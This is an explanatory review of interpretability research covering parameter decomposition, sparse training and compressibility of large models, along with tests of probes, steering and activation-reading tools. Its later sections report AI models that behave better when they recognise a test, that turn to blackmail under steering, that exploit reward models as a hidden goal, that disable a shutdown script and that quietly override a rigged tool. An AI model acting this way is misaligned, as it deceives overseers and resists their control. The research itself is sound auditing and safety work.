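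Testing different combinations matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose piece A adds 5 to a score and piece B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes them together could classify both as unnecessary. If the method instead shrinks each piece by its own random factor, the error is 5 times the difference between the two factors, and the average error is about 1.7. A search for the worst combination would keep A and remove B, giving an error of 5.

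Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added that search. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = β₁ · (error under the worst combination found) + β₂ · (error under random combinations) + β₃ · (total importance) + β₄ · (frequency penalty) + β₅ · (size of the remainder)

The remainder is the part of the original weights that the pieces miss. The frequency penalty discourages pieces that are important on many tokens, because these may combine unrelated mechanisms.

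They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. This appears to be the largest language model that anyone has decomposed in full this way. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on the test:

| Version of the model | Loss (nats) | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
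|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 scored 10 percent on a similar measure when activations were replaced at a single layer, while these figures are for every layer at once. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. Their method also gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders under the standard training objectives, but not when the objectives matched.

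The decomposition also covers attention, where transcoders do not apply. Its pieces can span several heads, and two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions, a practical test of whether they had understood that part of the model.

The decomposition performs poorly on the worst-case test. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the model's output differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, and the model no longer behaved like the original at all. Some fragility is acceptable, because a long enough search can exploit random noise and break even a correct decomposition, but nobody has yet established how much searching a faithful one should withstand.

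The team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about" in a post that LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) released as a narration in May, but this is still a forecast. A hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used the pieces to control what the model learned about German, but it worked with the same 67-million-parameter model.

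### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise, so when the nonzero weights are scattered, it is often faster to multiply all the zeros as well than to skip them.

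Better software could help, but only with part of training. For each weight matrix, training performs three multiplications of similar size. One produces the layer's output, one passes the error back to earlier layers, and one calculates how every weight should change. The first two could skip the zeros, but the third cannot at present, because a weight that is zero now may need to become nonzero in place of another at the next step. Skipping zeros in the first two would save at most two-thirds of this work.

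DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that sparse models show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier use. Gao and colleagues largely agree, and they expect sparse models never to match dense ones in efficiency, even on specialized hardware.

One of the developers, replying to the comment *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, called the estimate of 100 to 1,000 pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on making the method work at all. He still doubted that the method would reach parity, but thought an interpretable model 100 times behind the frontier, or about one GPT generation, would be extremely valuable. On that scale, a factor of 1,000 is about a generation and a half.

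The original comment argued that a constraint hurts performance only when it interferes with the structure training would otherwise find. A constraint that matched this structure could make models both more capable and easier to understand. Some evidence suggests that sparsity need not hurt performance. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse models trained on limited data matched dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer operations. But the level of sparsity was chosen for efficiency, not for readable circuits, and fewer operations do not always take less time on a chip.

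### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Gao's plan to work up from an interpretable GPT-1 to an interpretable GPT-2 does not require sparse training to use less compute. He hopes to use recurring patterns in the small models to design more efficient methods along the way, and his team suggests in its paper continuing up to the level of GPT-3. DeepMind's objection is therefore decisive against training frontier models this way, which nobody on Gao's team is proposing, but not against the plan.

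The plan depends on sparse and dense models having similar circuits, but the evidence for this so far is indirect. Both fail on long lists, and largely the same tokens are hard for both to predict, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. The overlap could occur even if their mechanisms differed, since some tokens are hard to predict by any method. Superposition in dense models might also make a circuit hard to find, even for a researcher who knew which one to look for.

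Even the first step, an interpretable GPT-1, is some way off. It would require explaining the whole model, and Gao says that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits his team isolated. GPT-1 was also trained on books, which are more varied than Python code. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers could interpret a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

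Parameter decomposition might avoid the objection about training costs because it doesn't require training a new language model. The largest model decomposed so far is more than half the size of GPT-1, which had about 117 million parameters. But splitting a model into 10,000 pieces does not by itself explain it, and frontier models are vastly larger.

If someone built an interpretable GPT-1, the most informative test would be to use it to study an ordinary GPT-2. Researchers would use circuits from the first model to predict specific, unobserved failures in the second, as they did with long lists, but for many behaviors chosen in advance. They would also compare the time this took with the time needed to study GPT-2 from scratch. If the predictions failed or the interpretable model saved no work, the plan would lose its main justification, even if the sparse circuits were clean.

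DeepMind's objection would no longer apply to parameter decomposition if the method worked on a model with a billion or more parameters. The pieces would have to reproduce that model at least as well as they reproduce the small one, including under a worst-case search, and the compute needed for decomposition would have to grow no faster than the compute needed to train the model. The objection would apply to this method too if the compute grew much faster, or if the number of pieces needed for each token rose into the hundreds of thousands.

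## Whether large models have short explanations at all

Bushnaq and colleagues split their small language model into pieces that would contain about 38 million numbers in total if each were the size of a piece from an MLP matrix. That is more than half as many numbers as the model itself contains. A decomposition can therefore be easier to read than the weights without being much shorter. Some critics doubt that large models have much shorter descriptions. If they are right, better tools would not help.

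A compact description of a model is much shorter than its weights but still predicts its behavior to a stated accuracy. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take 2 terabytes, so a 2-gigabyte description would be a thousand times shorter. The definition has to include the accuracy because every model has a short description, such as "it writes fluent English", if we tolerate enough error. It also matters whether the accuracy is averaged over ordinary text or guaranteed for every input, since a description can be right on average but wrong about the one prompt in a million that an auditor cares about.

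People often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether a compact description exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether a person could understand it. A billion digits from deep inside pi have a short description, the program that computes them, but someone who saw only the digits would probably never find it. A small network trained to imitate a large one is a shorter description that engineers can find, but it is no easier to read.

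### The case against

Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the compressibility argument in AI Frontiers. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a model could be compressed by this factor of at least a billion, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller one in the first place. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. Compression also discards unusual cases, where the risks often lie.

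This argument depends heavily on the kilobyte limit. Engineers understand an operating system by looking up the part they need, even though nobody can explain the whole system in a paragraph. A team could likewise consult a one-gigabyte description that is too long to memorize. The inference about smaller models is also uncertain, because a short description may take much longer to run than the original model, and training may not find the short version even if it exists.

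AI Frontiers also compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracing molecules. But they can describe it compactly in terms of pressure and temperature. Hendrycks uses the comparison to argue for working from the top down, and it is a reason to doubt explanations that start from individual weights, but it does not show that compact descriptions of models are impossible.

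A forum post, *the limited upside of interpretability*, makes the stronger claim that an advanced AI agent interacting with its environment will plausibly be computationally irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to predict what it does is to run it. If so, even a compact description would not save any work. The post accepts that coarser models of the agent could make reliable predictions, but only about a limited range of things.

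Networks may combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy heuristics. That would fit *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes the field's successes as real but based on highly incomplete understanding. Suppose a model uses a million rules, and each rule's importance is proportional to one divided by its rank. The top 1,000 rules then account for 52 percent of the total importance, the top 10,000 for 68 percent and the top 100,000 for 84 percent. Each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds 16 percentage points, so the last 16 points require 900,000 more rules. Early research on such a model would look very successful, but a complete explanation would be enormous.

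The numbers in that example are invented, but there is some reason to expect such a distribution. Michaud and colleagues, who sorted a small Pythia model's predictions into skills, proposed that networks learn skills as distinct units, starting with those that are useful most often. If the usefulness of skills falls off as a power law, larger models learn more of the rare ones. This would explain why performance improves smoothly with size, but it would also leave a longer tail of rare skills to explain in larger models.

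The commenter who questioned Gao's goal under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* worried that hidden structure anywhere in a network could overturn an answer about it. How serious this is depends on the question. Whether the model uses a Texas feature on a given prompt concerns a single computation, but whether it will ever help with a forged document concerns every input, so an answer that is certain to be right has to account for every part of the network that could matter. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but lost confidence because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the rest of the network.

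### How much space the facts take up

Some of what a model contains certainly has no short description. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general principles, so a model that can recall it must have stored it. Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) measured how many such facts a network can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, gave them random birth dates, universities and employers, and trained language models from scratch on their biographies. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to recall them as accurately as a model did. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities, for example, takes about 16 bits.

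After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the calculation for a model with a trillion parameters is:

10¹² parameters × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits = 250 gigabytes

If a model held that much, any description that predicted all its answers about those facts would need to be at least 250 gigabytes long. That is an eighth of the size of the weights at 16 bits each, and 250 million times the size of Hendrycks's kilobyte.

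However, 250 gigabytes is a ceiling. The models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would hold only about 6 gigabytes of useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge in total. The 250-gigabyte ceiling is more than 140 times that, so real models may not have enough facts to fill it.

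In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026; Bojie Li of Pine AI, not the co-author of the earlier study) tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. He wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to very obscure ones, whose answers models could not easily derive. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size, although other research suggests that the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months.

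This is good evidence that facts and skills compress differently, but the method makes the pattern look neater than it is. Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which tends to strengthen the relationship between accuracy and size. He also chose questions that reasoning would not help with, so the result does not show what share of a real model's parameters holds facts of this kind.

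A description could also save space by referring to an encyclopedia, for example by stating that the model answers as Wikipedia does on any subject mentioned more than a certain number of times in its training text. Li argues that models have a rough frequency cutoff like this. The rule would take only a few sentences and predict most factual answers, but it would miss the model's particular errors and the facts near the cutoff.

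The storage argument rules out a short, self-contained description of everything a large model knows. This is less of a problem for interpretability, because people can understand how a library works without reading the books. Interpretability depends more on whether the machinery that looks up and uses the facts has a short description.

Separating the machinery from the facts may be hard, though. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even models without MLP layers stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, so facts do not have to be stored in any one kind of component. An auditor also could not ignore the stored facts, because a rule such as "behave differently when this phrase appears" might take up no more space than a few stored birthdays and could be anywhere among billions of harmless entries.

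### Whether the machinery could be short

The best general reason to hope for short explanations is that models now need fewer parameters for the same skills. According to the research that Li cites, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Much of the older model's size was evidently unnecessary for those abilities. But the newer model may reach the same scores by different means and make different mistakes, so it doesn't describe the older one. It also still takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

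Models also reuse parts, which shortens the description because each shared part needs explaining only once. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B are used in four kinds of addition, and the intermediate Texas step appears in both Claude and Gemma. Researchers noticed these cases partly because shared parts are easier to find, so the cases do not show how much of a model is shared.

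*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why sharing and separation could so greatly reduce the number of dimensions a model needs. Suppose a text depends on ten independent factors, such as its topic and tone, and the model represents each with a vector of three probabilities. Representing every combination would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, dimensions. If each factor instead has its own set of directions, perpendicular to all the others, the model needs only 20 dimensions, two per factor, because each set of three probabilities adds up to 1. This loses no information if the factors are independent. The paper's Factored World Hypothesis is that models represent the world this way. To the extent that it is true, researchers could explain each factor separately.

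### Computing in superposition

Theorists have also worked out how much a network can compute with overlapping features. They usually study the logical operation AND. For example, a feature for "capital of Texas" might be active only when the features for "capital" and "Texas" are both active. The theory assumes that only a few features are active at a time, because the interference between them would otherwise be too great.

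In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed networks that alternate layers of logical operations with layers that correct errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, such a network of width d can emulate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, so 10,000 neurons per layer could emulate a circuit about a million features wide. The circuit would have clearly separate parts even though the network's weights would look tangled.

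Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found the first lower bounds. To compute m features that are arbitrary combinations of this kind, a network needs at least:

neurons: on the order of √(m log m)

bits of parameters: on the order of m log m

The first bound implies that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, or around 10 million for 10,000 neurons, ignoring a constant factor. A network that only stored features, without computing anything from them, could hold exponentially many. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains that Adler and Shavit's construction gets closer to the limit on computed features because it applies a threshold after each stage, while Hänni and colleagues' construction keeps approximate values.

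These results suggest that the number of features is finite and perhaps manageable, but they do not guarantee a short explanation. For example, a layer might compute a million ANDs, each combining two features chosen arbitrarily from a separate set of a million. Listing the pairs would take about 39 million bits, or 5 megabytes. By the formula above, the network would need roughly 4,500 neurons and about 20 million weights. The list is far more readable than the weights because each line is a simple statement, but it is not much shorter, and the second bound shows that no method could shorten it much.

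The bound applies to arbitrary combinations. If the combinations follow a pattern, such as pairing every country with "capital of", a single sentence can replace thousands of lines. Whether a real model's machinery has a short description therefore depends on how regular its logic is, which the theory does not establish. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that small trained networks show some of these mechanisms, but that the solutions depend on the architecture and the training loss.

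### When a concept is in pieces

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training produces irregular mechanisms even for regular tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its color, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as an image and see everything the neuron does, which is impossible for a language model.

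Users of Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked, evolved a network that drew a skull. Researchers then used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train another network to draw the same skull. The two networks produced matching images but had different internal structures. The evolved network built the picture from regularities such as symmetry, and changing one of its weights often varied a meaningful property of the image. The trained network was disorganized, and changing its weights tended to break the image's regularities.

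Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They compare it to code that has slightly different copies of the same function in many files. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each function appears once and the network reuses it.

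A model's behavior can have a short description even when its mechanism does not. For example, a network could learn to draw a symmetrical picture by learning each half separately. "The right half mirrors the left" would correctly predict half the pixels from the other half, but it would be false as an account of how the network produces them. A short description that only predicts behavior is enough for forecasting, but ambitious interpretability also requires the description to match the computation.

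It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Each of these networks draws one image, while language models learn from far more varied data, which may favor reuse more strongly. The researchers describe their claim about large models as a hypothesis. Their example of different modules doing arithmetic for calculus and for physics is also hypothetical, and the shared addition neurons in Llama are evidence against it in at least one case. However, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that most current training methods are likely to produce fractured representations, because unified ones are rare among all the ways to solve a problem.

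Fracture might also be avoidable. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra training loss that encourages the regular patterns found in Picbreeder networks. If a similar loss worked for language models, it would change the models to make them easier to explain, as sparse training does. It would not shorten the explanations of existing models.

### Positions in between

Researchers might settle for short explanations that each hold only for some inputs. Most circuits are already like this, since they describe one sentence pattern or one task. A mathematician commenting under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether such explanations could together cover all the relevant data. Local explanations would be useful if researchers could tell when an input fell outside each one's range. But if there were a million ranges and each needed a page, the collection would be as hard to check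 as a long tail of heuristics.

ARC drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director separates two bets. The first is that every computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they found. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior it explains, so gradient descent could search for both. He gives this a less than 50 percent chance.

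The history of mathematics supports the first bet less than he suggests, because mathematicians mostly study patterns that arise from simple rules. A trained model's behavior also depends on billions of accidental details in its training text. ARC's ambition does not require a compact description, because its standard for full understanding can allow an explanation nearly as long as the weights.

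The director says that such an explanation of a chess program would never show that the program was not trying. It would only give a lower estimate of the chance of winning in games where that happened. He also says that the explanation could not teach anyone the rules of chess. An auditor could learn that something was likely to go wrong without learning why in terms a person could understand. The approach also depends on separating what a model has learned about the world from the mechanisms that use that knowledge, and ARC lists this separation among its most ambitious goals.

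A third possibility is to explain the parts of a model that we can understand and limit how much the rest can affect the output. Suppose the explained parts put one answer ahead of another by 5 points, and 10,000 unexplained parts can each shift the gap by up to 0.01. In the worst case they shift it by 100, so the explanation can't guarantee which answer comes out ahead. If they behave like independent random errors, their combined effect will typically be about 1 or less, and the leading answer will almost certainly not change. This approach would meet the commenter's objection without requiring anyone to examine all 10,000 parts.

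The errors may not be independent. Self-repair shows that parts of a network respond to one another, and training could have shaped thousands of small effects to work together. Someone searching for a harmful prompt would also be searching for an input on which the errors add up. A useful bound on the total error would require evidence about how the unexplained parts interact, which is less work than explaining them all but more than measuring their average size.

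### How to measure the length

These positions predict different relationships between the length of a description and its accuracy. ARC's practice of counting in bits suggests a way to combine the two:

total = length of the description + number of tokens × error per token

If a description predicts a model's output with an error of 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) per token, the error adds up to 18 megabytes over a billion tokens. A more detailed description that removed this error would be worthwhile if it added less than 18 megabytes, or less than 18 gigabytes over a trillion tokens. The best length therefore depends on how much behavior the description has to predict. Rare but dangerous behavior needs a separate test because it barely affects the average error.

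Researchers could start with models trained on a mixture of ordinary text and invented facts. They would know how many bits the invented facts contain, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and could subtract them from the length. They would then write descriptions of increasing length for models of several sizes and test them on new text. The possible results would favor different views:

- If the error falls almost to zero at a length that grows much more slowly than the model, the machinery is compact.
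- If each tenfold increase in length removes about the same amount of error, and some remains until the description is nearly as long as the weights, the long-tail picture is right.
- If researchers change how a model adds in one context and its addition elsewhere stays the same, the skill is fractured. If it changes everywhere, the model has one shared mechanism.
- If a computer can use the description to predict behavior more cheaply than by running the model, but people given the same description cannot predict it, the explanation is of ARC's kind.

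OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-4 give such a curve for one layer, and the fitted error levels off before it reaches zero. The curve covers only activations and one type of description, so either the long-tail picture or a poor choice of tool could explain the leveling off. Failure to find a short description can never prove that none exists. But if several unrelated methods produced curves with the same slope, and the slope did not improve as models grew, the limit would more likely be in the models than in the tools.

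## Practical results compared with simpler methods

Interpretability tools can be useful even if large models have no short explanation. If dictionaries and graphs capture something real about a model, they should help with tasks that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests. Nanda's team judges all interpretability research by tasks of this kind. The tools have to be compared with the best simple method, because a dictionary that detects harmful requests well is of little use if a much simpler classifier detects them better.

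### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar data

An ordinary probe gives a weight to every number in a model's activation vector, while a sparse probe uses only a few features from a dictionary. Researchers hoped that sparse probes would work better on unfamiliar data, since a feature that represents harmful requests should not respond to quirks of the training examples.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ordinary probes on Gemma 2 9B with probes that used only features from a learned dictionary. The task was to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into complying), and then tested them on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect on both the familiar and the unfamiliar data. A single feature could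 not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap with ordinary probes.

Ordinary probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when the researchers trained them on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the real activations. The reconstructions apparently lacked information about harmful intent, so reconstruction error can matter in practice.

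A broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), used 113 classification tasks to test whether sparse probes improve results when added to a set of ordinary methods. For each task, the method that scored best on validation data was chosen. With plenty of data, a sparse probe was chosen on 14 tasks, and adding sparse probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. Sparse probes also did not help on average when data was scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong. On eight test sets that differed from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression.

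In one failure that was easy to trace, a feature for mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. Its label was accurate for English text but misleadingly suggested that the feature tracked the concept in other languages too.

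The choice of baseline also made a large difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues limited both kinds of probe to the last token, sparse probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. The rate rose to 19.6 percent when only the sparse probes could read every token, but fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could too.

These results do not show that the features are meaningless, since even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help a probe only slightly, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also mentions a counterexample in a footnote. Nguyen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders seemed to make better classifiers for personally identifiable information, though they did worse than the alternative on English-only data. The advantage therefore seems to have depended on the other languages in the data, and a change of language is the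 kind of shift on which the living-room feature failed.

### Unlearning and steering

Dictionaries have not done much better at changing models. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, one group tried to make a model forget knowledge about bioweapons by holding related features at fixed values, but existing methods worked better. Smith and colleagues also cite a negative result on steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. Ablating features did beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when little labeled data was available. Smith and colleagues consider such successes niche, partly because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that a dictionary can easily capture.

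The best-known success for steering did not use a dictionary. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. A team led by Jack Lindsey made a vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to roughly 8 percent.

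A vector of this kind comes from two prompts that differ mainly in the concept of interest:

v = (activations on a prompt about being tested) − (activations on a matching prompt that is not)

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activation vector during the test, and α sets the steering strength. The best vector for Sonnet came from a single pair of prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although DeepMind's team says it would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

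The 8 percent figure may be confounded, because the prompt about being tested may also activate the model's representations of good behavior. If so, subtracting the vector would push the model toward misbehavior directly, whether or not it still represented the situation as a test. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but says it is important to check. The team also reports that several other vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet did not lead to blackmail. Those vectors may have suppressed only the mention of a test and not the internal representation of one, or the vector that did lead to blackmail may have had some additional effect.

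A later experiment on Sonnet by Gurnee and colleagues makes it more likely that subtracting the vector increases misbehavior only by hiding the test from the model. They removed the directions for words that suggest a test, which is less likely to introduce a harmful concept than subtracting a whole vector, and this also led to some blackmail. A more direct check would be to subtract the original vector in situations the model already takes to be real. If misbehavior rose there too, subtracting the vector would be doing more than hiding the test.

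### The hidden-objective game

Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden goal for their 2025 auditing game, in which players had to discover that goal. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal when they began tracing circuits in the same model.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It first learned about the supposed biases of reward models from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 of them. Later training taught it to act on 47 of these. Some players used sparse autoencoders to extract the goal, and DeepMind's team counts this among the technique's successes. But the players also had some of the synthetic documents, so the team objected that text search could do much of what the autoencoders did.

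Later experiments with AI agents as auditors support this objection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, whose agents succeeded with a dictionary trained on the model's own training data but failed when the dictionary's training data left out the synthetic documents. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiment, a dictionary trained on generic text did not reliably help in any combination of tools. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

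Plain text search did very well when the agents searched the right data. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the synthetic documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they expected the problem to be in that later data and mostly looked there.

The game may also have been easier than a real audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and gave an AI investigator various tools for finding them. Models that learned their behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being audited.

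### Asking a model about activations

Two newer tools skip both dictionaries and circuits and use a language model to put activations into words. One is the activation oracle, a copy of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about the original's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation vector v at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt. If h is the oracle's own activation there, the new value is:

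h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives the inserted vector the same length as h. Training used about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and the prediction of nearby words. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. For models that follow encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that used internals. For models whose outputs hint at a secret word but never include it, the oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent. The oracle also matched or beat the best method that didn't use internals on two of three secret-keeping tasks. That very simple method starts a message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

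It is hard to tell how much an oracle gets from activations beyond the text that produced them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models got about 14 percent of the facts right, compared with 5 percent without oracle training, and the rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 percent. The oracles were therefore getting information from the activations that was not in the prompt, but they were usually wrong and had not been trained to admit uncertainty.

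### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no questions. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The paper's versions of the verbalizer (V) and the reconstructor (R) recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. The loss rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not those descriptions are true.

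The verbalizer's descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they cannot check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way.

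Even so, the tool has solved a real problem. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied in Russian. The researchers then suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. To find this with an oracle, they would have had to think of the right question to ask, which would have been hard.

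In the hidden-objective game, agents with this tool could find the root cause without any training data. That is better than the dictionaries did, with some qualifications. The verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, so it had already learned from the synthetic documents. The researchers revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They also read the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for the biases. The output of a verbalizer for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who didn't know which layer to read could have missed the main finding.

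The computation required limits how widely auditors can use the method. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100s. The method also generates a description of about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to apply to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### By-products or a detour

The ambitious program has produced some useful by-products. Sparse dictionaries helped Smith and colleagues notice that formatting, such as closing brackets, could be used to tell which of their prompts were harmful. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Logistic regression turned out to expose them too, but this was easier to show once the errors were known. The feature was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences,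 as judged by a vote of three language models.

The argument that simpler methods would have been enough is strongest when researchers know what they are looking for, because they can then collect examples and train a probe or make a steering vector without a dictionary. Sometimes they don't need to examine the model's internals at all. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

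The Sonnet result favors one way of using a model's internals over another, and the skill of working with activations may be a by-product of ambitious interpretability research. The success of text search in the auditing game counts more against interpretability, because text search doesn't use internals. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that a future kind of sparse autoencoder might be useful even if current ones are not.

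### Whether any result needed a circuit

The direct comparisons above covered features, vectors, descriptions and prompts, and none tested a circuit. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2024 study that used circuits of features to find and remove bias in a classifier, but they note that it examined a single example.

Circuits have been more useful for checking explanations. In one test of Opus 4.6, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. An attribution graph supported this explanation. It showed that the model attended to both numbers, but more strongly to its own. The two methods complement each other, because a description of one activation cannot show how the model combined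 the two numbers. But researchers could have tested the same explanation by giving the model a calculation too hard to do without the tool.

The finding that most plausibly needed a circuit is Lindsey and colleagues' distinction between a hidden goal and a habit of recommending chocolate. But a researcher who had found the feature for the goal could have tested this without a circuit, by switching the feature off and seeing whether the model still answered "Chocolate". The graph also identified the recipe features that produced the habit, which someone would need to know to remove the habit by editing the model.
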